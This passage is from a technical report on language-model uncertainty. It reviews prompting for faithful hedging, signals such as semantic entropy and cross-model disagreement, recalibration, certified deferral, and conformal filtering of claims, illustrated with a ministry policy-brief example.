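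More elaborate instructions helped only a little. The best of twelve strategies, which included worked examples, step-by-step reflection and promises of a reward, raised a model's average score by up to 0.08 over a simple request. Telling models that they had a "shy and bashful personality" lowered the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, perhaps because the instruction softened confident answers as well as doubtful ones.

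MetaFaith's own method has a language model write the instructions. This model receives a "master prompt" that describes the goal and one strategy, and it writes ten system prompts that follow the strategy. The operator can then use any of the ten with the underlying model. One strategy tells the underlying model to reflect on its confidence before it answers. Another tells it that it has high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning it is good at sensing when its own answers are right. The most successful strategy combines this claim with a list of hedges and the probabilities that people attach to them.

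Across 14 models and ten sets of questions, the combined prompts raised average faithfulness by up to 0.30 over no instruction and by up to 0.24 over a simple request. They mostly left accuracy unchanged. The study also tested the two parts of the prompts separately on PopQA, a set of factual questions about people and works. The table shows both averages where prompts written by GPT-4o and by Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave different results.

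| Model | Simple request | With list of hedges | With claim of self-knowledge | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

These results only partly fit the scale hypothesis. The list of hedges is a kind of external scale, and it produced at least half of the total gain for every model. But the claim of self-knowledge, which is much closer to naming a virtue, did as well or slightly better without a list. Models may need less outside help with faithfulness than with evidence fit, because the information that the wording has to match is already in the model.

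Three graduate students compared answers in 120 cases (40 questions, each put to three models). In 83% of cases, they preferred the way answers expressed confidence with MetaFaith to the way they did with the simple request. The students judged how helpful the wording seemed, and the study didn't test whether it led them to better decisions. The faithfulness scores rely on Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate how decisive a sentence sounds, and its ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.67).

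An instruction designed to improve a model by one standard can also make it worse by another. MetaFaith tested Fact-and-Reflection, an existing prompting method meant to bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy by having it first set out relevant facts and reflect on them. Across four models and four sets of questions, faithfulness was between 0.51 and 0.62 with the simple request, but only between 0.17 and 0.29 with Fact-and-Reflection.

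### Whether hedges have stable meanings

These faithfulness scores are based on how people would interpret hedges. A model might use "perhaps" differently, such as for claims that it repeats 90% of the time. If it did so consistently, software could replace "perhaps" with a phrase that readers would understand correctly.

Liu and Cohan tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they took the sentences in which a model used it, scored the model's confidence in each sentence by checking the sentence against repeated answers, and averaged the scores. If "I think" appeared in three sentences with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its average would be 0.7. They then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence when it used the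 same hedge elsewhere.

On new questions from the same set, the values were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. On a different set, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a translation table built on science questions could be badly wrong on another subject.

The values were also close together. For GPT-5, their standard deviation was about 16% of their mean. If the mean were 0.80, a typical hedge would be only about 0.13 away from it, which leaves little room for a difference between "likely" and "possibly". Liu and Cohan reject the explanation that the models were confident about everything, because confidence usually ranged from 0 to 1 within a task. But a range doesn't show where most answers fall, and a model that seldom contradicts itself will have high values for nearly all its hedges.

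Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one task to another. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3 32B. However, the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. Without that marker, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. For these two models, the reliable signal was mostly whether a sentence had a hedge at all.

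Liu and Cohan also gave four models a system prompt in the style of MetaFaith, and it pushed the values of the hedges even closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, their relative spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. Such a prompt can make a model's wording more faithful as people read it, while making its hedges less distinct from one another. If an operator adds one, a later layer may not be able to use the model's hedges as a finely graded scale.

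### Warning a forecaster against overconfidence

Forecasts allow a more direct test because they can eventually be checked against what happened. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models to give probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions about events at the end of 2024, after the models' training data ended. They compared a plain request with 37 variations.

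They scored each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

One variation told the models to "be cautious of overconfidence" and consider the uncertainties carefully. It had no measurable effect on accuracy and hardly changed the forecasts, which were on average 13.4 percentage points away from 50% with the plain request and 13.7 points away with the warning. The warning may have had little to correct, since the models were already giving cautious probabilities, but it also would not have helped if the forecasts had needed to be bolder.

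Two prompts made the forecasts clearly worse. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an initial probability and updates it with evidence, raised the Brier score by 0.030. Having the model propose several answers, evaluate them and select one raised it by 0.033. Both prompts also moved the forecasts further from 50%. Prompts about base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened, seemed to help slightly. They lowered the score by 0.011 to 0.019, but the improvement was statistically significant only in the simpler of the two planned analyses.

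In a second round, Schoenegger and colleagues added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tried 18 longer prompts. Some combined the more promising prompts from the first round, and others came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt generators or from earlier forecasting research. None reliably improved on the plain request, and one written by expert human forecasters made the results worse. All of these models date from 2024 and worked without fresh news, so newer models might respond better.

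The trial weakly supports the scale hypothesis. The base-rate prompts, which pointed to something outside the model, may have helped a little, while the warning, which named a virtue, had no effect. But Bayesian reasoning is also an external standard, and asking for it made results worse. A base-rate prompt also helps only if the model knows the base rate.

### What an instruction leaves out

A prompt can specify how to word a weak claim, but the model still has to identify which claims are weak. In the guideline study, expert panels had already rated every statement and published the ratings. When a model drafts an original analysis or summarises a study from last week, it has no such ratings to draw on.

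Even with the full GRADE template in its system prompt, the ministry's model would have to work out that the evidence on cataract fees is of low certainty. Maida and colleagues suggest giving the model the guideline text together with its ratings, or having it report the recommendation and the quality of the evidence in separate fields. Separate fields would make a wrong rating easier to spot but wouldn't correct it. Supplying the ratings would solve the problem for the cataract question, because reviewers have already graded that evidence. For an ungraded claim, the ministry would need some other way to find out how doubtful it is before the instruction could be effective.

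## How can a layer tell which claims are doubtful?

If no expert has graded a claim, a layer has to look for signs of doubt in how models respond to it. It can ask the model how sure it is, repeat the question, ask other models the same question, or read the model's reasoning. Each method gives a score, which is useful to the extent that it ranks right claims above wrong ones.

### Asking the model

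Verbalised confidence is the signal that takes the least computation to obtain. One prompt usually asks for an answer and a confidence score together, which adds only a few words to the reply. But the scores vary too little. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 openly available models rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and compared each rating with the probability the model had given to its chosen answer. Across eight sets of questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135 (1 would be perfect agreement), partly because many ratings clustered near the top of the scale. Maximin Lange, who has tested models on medical cases, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a model would give the same score for a patient unlike any in its training as for a textbook case.

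Confidence scores also change for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert than when told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy was similar. A system prompt that begins "You are a senior analyst" may therefore raise the scores without improving the analysis.

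Xu and colleagues asked models for their confidence before they answered any questions. In their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, they show a model ten questions and ask how many it can answer correctly, then ask for the answers in a separate prompt. They tested three models from 2024 on high-school, college and expert questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The table shows expected calibration error, averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level.

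| Way of asking | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence together | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Several guesses, each with a probability | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Ten answers and an estimate of how many are right | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Estimate for ten questions, without answering | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

(These averages come from the study's results for each subject. Its own column of averages appears to swap GPT-4o's figures with Claude's, so the 58% improvement it reports for GPT-4o should be about 43%.)

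The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both formats produce one estimate for ten questions. Leaving out the answers reduced the error for all three models. But the method did worse on some easy subjects. Llama 3 got 90% of the college biology questions right, and its calibration error rose from 0.01 with the usual format to 0.17 without the answers. With 90% accuracy, its confidence could hardly have been 17 points too high, so it must mostly have been too low.

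A bigger drawback for a layer that adds hedges is that an estimate of "seven out of ten" doesn't show which three answers are doubtful. The method could help the ministry find the topics its model handles badly, but not the sentences in a draft that need a "may".

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a method that gives each answer a confidence score. They put the question and answer in a single user message and ask the model how confident it is that "the answer", rather than "your answer", is correct. This takes one extra short call. Across six open models on MMLU, average calibration error fell from 0.61 to 0.43 when the models gave percentages, and from 0.50 to 0.24 when they chose from a scale of words. The second result, the paper's best, cut the error by about half, although the paper describes the 0.26 fall as a 26% improvement. With GPT-5.2, the error fell by about 0.09 for percentages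 and 0.11 for words.

These gains may be smaller in practice. The models judged all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered the models' confidence would have reduced the error. A deployed layer would check only the answer the model chose, which is right much more often. The study also doesn't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether the new format separates right answers from wrong ones any better or only lowers the scores. The format still takes little enough extra work to be a sensible default.

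### Asking again and grouping the answers by meaning

Repeated sampling measures how much a model's answers vary instead of relying on its stated confidence. If the model hasn't learned a fact, its answer may change from one attempt to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right mutation of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

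That example comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The difficulty they set out to solve is that answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but a program that compares strings of words would count them as two. Semantic entropy measures the variation in meaning, in three steps:

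1. Sample several answers to the same question. The study used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model or a smaller specialised program can judge.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread among them.

If p is the share of answers in each group, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

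Suppose the ministry asks its model ten times how waiving fees affects the uptake of cataract surgery. In seven answers, worded differently, uptake roughly doubles. In two it rises by about a quarter, and in one it doesn't change. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers matched and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differed.

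This version only counts answers, so it works through any text interface. Another version weights each answer by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting performed about as well. The program has to generate ten full answers and then compare them. Even if all ten agree, it has to compare nine of them with the first, in both directions, which takes 18 short calls if a language model judges them.

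Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping and 0.70 for P(True). P(True) shows the model its sampled answers, asks whether one of them is true, and uses the probability the model gives to the word "true". The tests used open models from 2023 and questions with short factual answers.

Grouping can wrongly separate answers that differ in a way that doesn't matter. In one case, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The program put them in separate groups, which made the model look uncertain even though its answers agreed on the year. Semantic entropy also gives one score for the whole question, whichever answer the draft contains. If the ministry's draft contained the one answer in ten that uptake doesn't change, it would get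 the same 0.80 as the majority view. Counting how many samples contradict the draft, as Yona and colleagues do for their faithfulness score, avoids this.

Repetition can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. All ten samples come from the same learned probabilities, so if the model learned a common misconception from its training text, every sample will repeat it. The entropy is then zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical work, but such a gate would let through any outdated treatment that the model recommends consistently.

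### Asking other models

A model trained by a different company may not share the mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, developed a score based on this idea at MIT. It takes two answers from each of five models and converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a program can calculate how similar any two answers are. The score has two parts:

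- self-inconsistency = 1 − average similarity among the target model's own answers
- extra disagreement = average similarity among its own answers − average similarity to the group's answers

Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.60 to the group's answers. Its self-inconsistency is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which looks safe, but its extra disagreement with the group is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, for a total of 0.40. The 0.95 cancels out when the two parts are added, so the total is 1 minus the model's similarity to the group.

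The researchers compared this total with self-inconsistency alone, using ten answers for each, on ten tasks and five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With all results pooled, AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.746. The largest average gain, 0.15, was on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The gains on a set of conversational questions and on German-to-English translation were nearly as large, but they are less reliable because each model made only three to nine errors on the 100 examples in each of these tasks.

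On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is little better than guessing. On TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, the total's AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.63 depending on the model. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers. Shared misconceptions would have the same effect, since models that learned the same falsehood will agree on it.

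The other models do not have to be stronger than the one being tested. On trivia questions, adding a group of small models improved the ranking even for a model with 32 billion parameters. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that using models from different companies worked better than more complex approaches. The ministry would therefore need contracts with several suppliers and permission to send them all the same material, which could be difficult if the draft is confidential.

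### Reading the model's working

A reasoning model's final answer may leave out doubts that appear in its working. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count two kinds of phrase in it. Hedges, such as "maybe" or "not sure", express doubt. Verification phrases, such as "let me check" or "substitute back", suggest that the model is doing something about it. The hedge-to-verify ratio is:

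ratio = hedges ÷ (verification phrases + 1)

Reasoning that contains six hedges and two verification phrases has a ratio of 2. With five verification phrases, the ratio would be 1. Because models differ in vocabulary, a program builds a separate word list for each one from 90 samples of its reasoning, whose answers don't need to be marked right or wrong.

The full SELFDOUBT score combines the ratio with the model's stated confidence. It adds the number of standard deviations the ratio is below that model's average to the number the stated confidence is above its average. An answer with a ratio one standard deviation below average and a stated confidence half a standard deviation above average scores 1.5. The method needs only one answer from the model, but the supplier has to show the model's reasoning or at least a summary of it.

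Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. When the working contained no hedges, the answer was right 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% overall. A quarter of all answers had no hedges in their working, but the share was 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose summaries were too sparse for the method to work. The researchers rechecked the 54 apparent errors by hand and concluded that only eight were real, which would raise the accuracy to 99.4%. They didn't recheck the answers marked as right, so the recheck could only raise the accuracy.

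The ratio depends on style, so combining layers could cause trouble. A system prompt that tells the model to express more doubt, or to check its work, might change the number of hedges or verification phrases in the working without changing the quality of the answer. Pandey and colleagues did not test this. An operator who adds such a prompt should build the word lists and averages after adding it.

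Some methods read the model's internal activations. Typically, researchers train a small classifier to predict from them whether an answer is right. In a comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, one such classifier had an AUROC of 0.69 and did worse on kinds of question that were absent from its training. Users of commercial interfaces can rarely try this, because those interfaces return only text and sometimes token probabilities. Pandey and colleagues note that commercial reasoning models don't supply token probabilities for their reasoning steps.

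### Which signal separates best?

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 in its original study, but only 0.58 when Hamidieh and colleagues tested it on Mistral 7B, although both studies included a Mistral model of that size and shared some question sets. Hamidieh and colleagues used a setting that makes repeated answers less varied, which may explain part of the gap. In their test, the cross-model score reached 0.72, the best of the other methods reached 0.64, and P(True) did no better than chance.

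The SELFDOUBT study offers the broadest comparison on recent models. The table gives the average AUROC over its seven models and three question sets.

| Signal | What the layer needs | Answers to generate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT | Working and stated confidence | 1 | 0.79 |
| Length of working plus stated confidence | Working and stated confidence | 1 | 0.78 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | Working | 1 | 0.75 |
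| Stated confidence | Text | 1 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | Text | 10 | 0.74 |
| Length of working | Working | 1 | 0.70 |

SELFDOUBT's lead over the second method, which treats longer reasoning as a sign of doubt, could be due to chance. Its lead over stated confidence and semantic entropy is statistically significant. However, multiple-choice questions put semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because grouping answers by meaning helps little when there are only a few fixed options.

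Stated confidence does surprisingly well here, given how weakly it followed the models' internal probabilities in Zhang and colleagues' study. The results are compatible because those probabilities are an imperfect guide to whether an answer is right, and the models in the SELFDOUBT study are mostly newer and all write out their working. A ministry with a recent reasoning model can sensibly start with stated confidence and the visible working, and get other models' answers only for the claims that matter most. Even the best score in the table ranks about one pair in five the wrong way round.

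### What changes in long analysis

Nearly all of these results come from questions with one short answer. A policy brief contains dozens of claims, and a single score for the whole document would not show which ones to hedge. The layer therefore first has to split the text into separate claims.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 150 factual claims from 21 short biographies written by GPT-4. They had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, because if GPT-4 had just rewritten the sentence, it might have described the person's family instead of their career. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. They then averaged the results across each claim's questions to get its score. These scores ranked true claims above false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly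 whether each claim was likely to be true.

The number of model calls grows quickly. A brief with 40 claims, two questions per claim and three answers per question would need 240 extra answers, plus calls to split the text, write the questions and group the results.

Splitting also loses the connections between claims. Suppose the ministry's draft says: "Waiving fees nearly doubled uptake, and cost is the main barrier in rural districts, so the scheme should be extended there." A program could extract two factual claims and a recommendation. Both factual claims might score well even if the inference from them to the recommendation is weak, for example because the studies all took place in cities. A layer that scores claims one at a time would miss that weakness because no single claim contains it.

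Another problem is that the recommendation has no single right answer. If ten drafts recommend different schemes, the ministry may have several reasonable options, and the disagreement doesn't mean that the model is wrong about any of them. Hamidieh and colleagues saw something similar when models summarised news articles. Good summaries can differ widely, and for Qwen 2.5 7B, the extra disagreement with other models had an AUROC of 0.31, so it tended to be higher for good summaries than for bad ones. A layer that turned such scores into hedges would weaken the wrong sentences. Narrower questions may help, such as whether cost is a barrier in rural districts at all instead of which barrier matters most.

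Forecasts need separate treatment because the claim may itself be a probability. If a model gives a 55% chance of a ceasefire in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero, even though the forecast is close to even odds. Repeated sampling measures how stable the estimate is. The wording of the forecast should reflect the 55%, and the stability matters at most for how much confidence the analyst places in that figure.

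Nobody can check a forecast when it is written, or a lawyer's view that a contract clause is enforceable until a court rules on it, which may take years or never happen. A layer can still score these claims, but its owner can't yet know whether the scores separate good judgements from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues advise testing stated confidence on held-out cases before using it to control decisions. For forecasts, those would be past questions with known outcomes, preferably from after the model's training data ends, since the data may otherwise include the outcomes. For legal views, they could be decided cases, although the disputes that reach a judgment may be unlike the ones a client asks about. An organisation that collects such cases can also use them to correct the scores.

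## What can recalibration and deferral achieve, and what can they never do?

Suppose the health ministry has checked 200 of its model's past claims and recorded each claim's confidence score and whether the claim was right. It can use this record to recalibrate new scores and to decide which claims should go to a human. Both depend on the existing scores, whether those come from the model's own statements, repeated answers or other models. If the scores barely separate right claims from wrong ones, recalibrating them will not change that.

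### Three ways to correct a score

Two of the standard methods work on log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds, or logit, of a confidence c is the natural logarithm of c ÷ (1 − c). It is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below it. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds z back into a probability.

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a single positive number, T:

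corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) ÷ T)

If T is above 1, every score moves towards 50%. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by a slope, a, and adds an intercept, b:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

A program picks the value of T, or of a and b, that makes the corrected scores best fit the record of past claims. Suppose the ministry's record gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.6. A raw score of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. Half of that is 1.47, and subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.87, or a probability of about 71%.

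| Raw score | Log-odds | After slope and intercept | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.87 | 71% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.09 | 52% |
| 60% | 0.41 | −0.40 | 40% |

*Isotonic regression* fits a step function to the record instead of a fixed formula. Its only condition is that a higher raw score never receives a lower corrected score. This makes it more flexible than the other two methods, but it often gives several different raw scores the same corrected score.

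### Why the order stays the same

All three scores in the table fell, but their order did not change. Any strictly increasing correction, including temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope, preserves the order of the scores. AUROC depends only on that order, so these corrections don't change it.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that the same limit applies to deferral. Suppose the ministry lets the model answer only when the raw score is at least 80%. After recalibration, a threshold of 52% would let through the same claims. Any threshold on the corrected scores matches some threshold on the raw ones, so the ministry faces the same trade-off between how many claims the model handles and how many errors get through. Isotonic regression can only reduce the choice of thresholds, because claims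 that share a corrected score must pass or fail together. In Shen's experiments, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five.

The limit applies when one formula corrects every claim. If the ministry fits separate formulas for clinical and economic questions, a raw 90% might become 85% for clinical claims and 60% for economic ones, which would change how claims rank across the two topics. The improvement then comes from using the topic as extra information, and the ministry needs a separate record of checked claims for each topic.

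Temperature scaling also cannot move a score from above 50% to below it, because dividing positive log-odds by a positive number leaves them positive. If every raw score is above 50% and the model is right less than half the time, no temperature can bring its average confidence down to its accuracy. For such a model that is right 22.4% of the time, the calibration error cannot fall below 0.5 − 0.224 = 0.276. Shen measured 0.283 for a model with that accuracy. Platt scaling avoids the problem because its intercept can move scores below 50%. Temperature scaling works better when a layer has access to the model's probabilities for all the options of a multiple-choice question, since a high temperature then moves four options towards 25% each.

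### Eleven small models

Shen tested these limits on eleven openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and stated its confidence as a whole number. For each of the 22 combinations of model and question set, Shen used 200 questions to fit the corrections and the rest to test them (1,271 for ARC-Challenge and 617 for TruthfulQA).

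The models' stated confidence hardly depended on their ability, and its median was between 80% and 100% in every combination. So the larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to that range. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
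| Gemma 3 12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.067 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.629 |

Platt scaling reduced the calibration error in 21 of the 22 combinations, in the best case to about 0.02. The paper reports an improvement in all 22, but the error of Qwen2.5 14B on ARC rose slightly. AUROC never exceeded about 0.66, and for the smallest models it was close to 0.5. After correction, Gemma 3 12B's average confidence is close to its accuracy of 89%, but the scores barely help identify the 11% of its answers that are wrong.

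These models were small, and all the questions were multiple-choice. Stated confidence ranked answers better in the SELFDOUBT comparison, which used mostly newer reasoning models and found an average AUROC of 0.75. The low AUROC figures may not apply to larger models, though the proof about ranking applies to models of any size.

### Deferral with a guaranteed error rate

Deferral needs a threshold, and the ministry will want to know how many errors to expect above it. Suppose the ministry decides in advance to let the model answer whenever the corrected score is at least 70%. In its record, 100 claims met this threshold, and five were wrong. The true error rate could still be higher than 5%, because the ministry may have been lucky with these 100 claims.

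The Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the true error rate is about 10.2%, the rate at which five or fewer errors in 100 would occur only 5% of the time. The ministry can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 10.2%, as long as future claims resemble the ones it checked. This record would narrowly miss an error budget of 10%. Even with no errors, the ministry would need to check at least 29 claims to meet a 10% budget and at least 59 to meet a 5% budget.

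The calculation assumes that the ministry fixed the threshold before looking at the errors. If it tries twenty thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, that threshold may look good only by chance. Shen's procedure corrects for this by dividing the 5% risk of a false assurance among the candidate thresholds. With twenty candidates, each gets 0.25%, and the upper limit on the error rate for five errors in 100 rises from 10.2% to about 14.4%.

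With a budget of 20% errors, this procedure certified only three of the 22 combinations to answer without a human:

| Model and task | Questions answered | Errors among them in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In one case from the third row, the model gave a correct answer with 100% stated confidence. Platt scaling lowered the confidence to 94%, and the system released the answer. On a legal question about domestic violence, the model gave a wrong answer with 90% stated confidence. The scaling lowered this to 69.6%, just below the threshold of 70.2%, so the system deferred the question.

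With an error budget of 10%, no combination passed, partly because the calibration set was small. Even if the threshold is fixed in advance and all 200 answers pass it, a model can be certified only if at most 12 (6%) are wrong, and the best model was wrong on about 8% of its test questions. A model can therefore be refused a certificate even when its error rate is within the budget. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the ARC test questions correctly, so its error rate was just over half the 20% budget, but it received no certificate. It might well have passed with a larger calibration set.

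Some guarantees limit the expected share of all cases that are both released and wrong, rather than the error rate among released answers. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers such a guarantee for a gate between the model and its users, which releases an answer, withholds it or passes it on according to a single score. With 1,000 questions and a 5% limit, the gate may release 50 wrong answers on average. If it releases 900 answers, those 50 are less than 6% of what users see. If it releases only 100, half of them could be wrong and the system would still be within the limit. A ministry whose staff see only the released answers needs a limit on the error rate among those, which Shen's procedure provides.

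### Removing claims until the rest are safe

Sending a whole policy brief to a human because of one doubtful sentence would be wasteful. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a method that removes the doubtful claims and keeps the rest. It uses conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that derive guarantees from the ranking of past cases. The method works as follows:

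1. A language model splits each of a set of past answers into separate claims, and people check every claim.
2. A program scores the claims. The best-performing score in the study counted how often each claim reappeared in five other answers to the same question.
3. For each past answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims.
4. It sorts these thresholds and picks one high enough for the target. With 49 past answers and a target of 90%, it picks the 45th from the bottom.
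5. When the model writes a new answer, the program deletes every claim that scores below this threshold, and a language model joins the remaining claims into a text.

The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, though nobody knows it yet. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, this threshold is equally likely to fall into any of the 50 positions before, between and after the 49 known ones. In 45 of those positions, it is no higher than the 45th known threshold, so using the 45th gives at least a 45/50, or 90%, chance that every remaining claim is true. For n past answers and an allowed error rate α, the program picks threshold number (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

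Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three sets. For short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. For questions people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. For maths problems, removing a tenth of the claims also raised it by about 15 points.

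The target is demanding because it applies to the whole answer. If an answer has ten claims and each is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. To reach 90%, each claim would have to be about 99% likely to be true. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on biographies, maths problems and search questions, and found that it became much less useful at high targets because it left answers empty or uninformative.

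An empty answer counts as a success under the guarantee, because it contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many answers are empty and whether the remaining text answers the question. They add that filtering can only remove claims, so it can't supply a fact the model left out.

Filtering can also remove useful information from the answers it keeps. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4's answer listed four people called John Estes and included a caveat that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered version described only the blues musician, so the reader no longer learned that the name was ambiguous. Deletion also removes overstated claims that a hedge could fix. If the score for "waiving fees increases uptake" is too low, the filter removes the sentence, although "may increase" would serve the ministry better. Mohri and Hashimoto's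 theory also covers replacing a claim with a less specific one, but the version they tested only deletes claims.

Gaps in an argument are harder to repair. If a filter removes the claim that cost is the main barrier in rural districts, the recommendation to extend the scheme there may stay in the text without its reason. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension that maps which claims depend on which and requires the remaining text to make sense as an argument. This only works if someone knows the true dependencies, and often no one does. A language model could instead join the remaining claims into a coherent text, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that this brings back the risk of invented claims. The original guarantee holds for the finished text only if the model adds nothing and leaves nothing out.

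When Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's claims, they counted subjective statements as correct. Under that rule, a recommendation in a professional analysis, such as "the scheme should be extended", could never count as an error, so the guarantee would give the ministry no assurance about the sentence that matters most to it.

### Giving the human something to work with

Deferral improves the final result only if the human does better than the model on the deferred cases, which tend to be the hard ones. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that reads reports of spinal MRI scans and estimates the probability that a patient has a particular narrowing of the spine. It also gives the human the best reason for and the best reason against the diagnosis.

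The system measures certainty by how far the probability p is from 50%:

certainty = 2 × |p − 0.5|

A probability of 60% gives a certainty of 0.2, while 97% and 3% both give 0.94. Cases below a chosen level of certainty go to a human, together with the reasons.

Strong and colleagues retrained a 13-billion-parameter model for this task and trained a small classifier on its internal activations, so the system isn't a pure wrapper. The classifier's probabilities were much better calibrated than the ones the model stated in its text, with an error of 0.01 compared with 0.27. Both were still good at choosing which cases to defer. When the researchers removed the least certain cases step by step and averaged the accuracy on the rest, they got 0.997 for the classifier and 0.988 for the stated probabilities. This fits Shen's proof, since deferral depends on the order of the scores. Both accuracy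 figures look better than they are, because about 95% of the correct judgements were "no", so a system that always answered "no" would be right about 95% of the time.

The same imbalance can hide bad calibration, because most scores in such data are confident "no" judgements, which dominate the usual average. Strong and colleagues sorted the scores into ten bands, then divided 30% of the weight equally among the bands and 70% according to the number of cases in each. On this measure, the classifier's calibration error rose from 0.01 to 0.08. A ministry that screens for something rare should make a similar adjustment.

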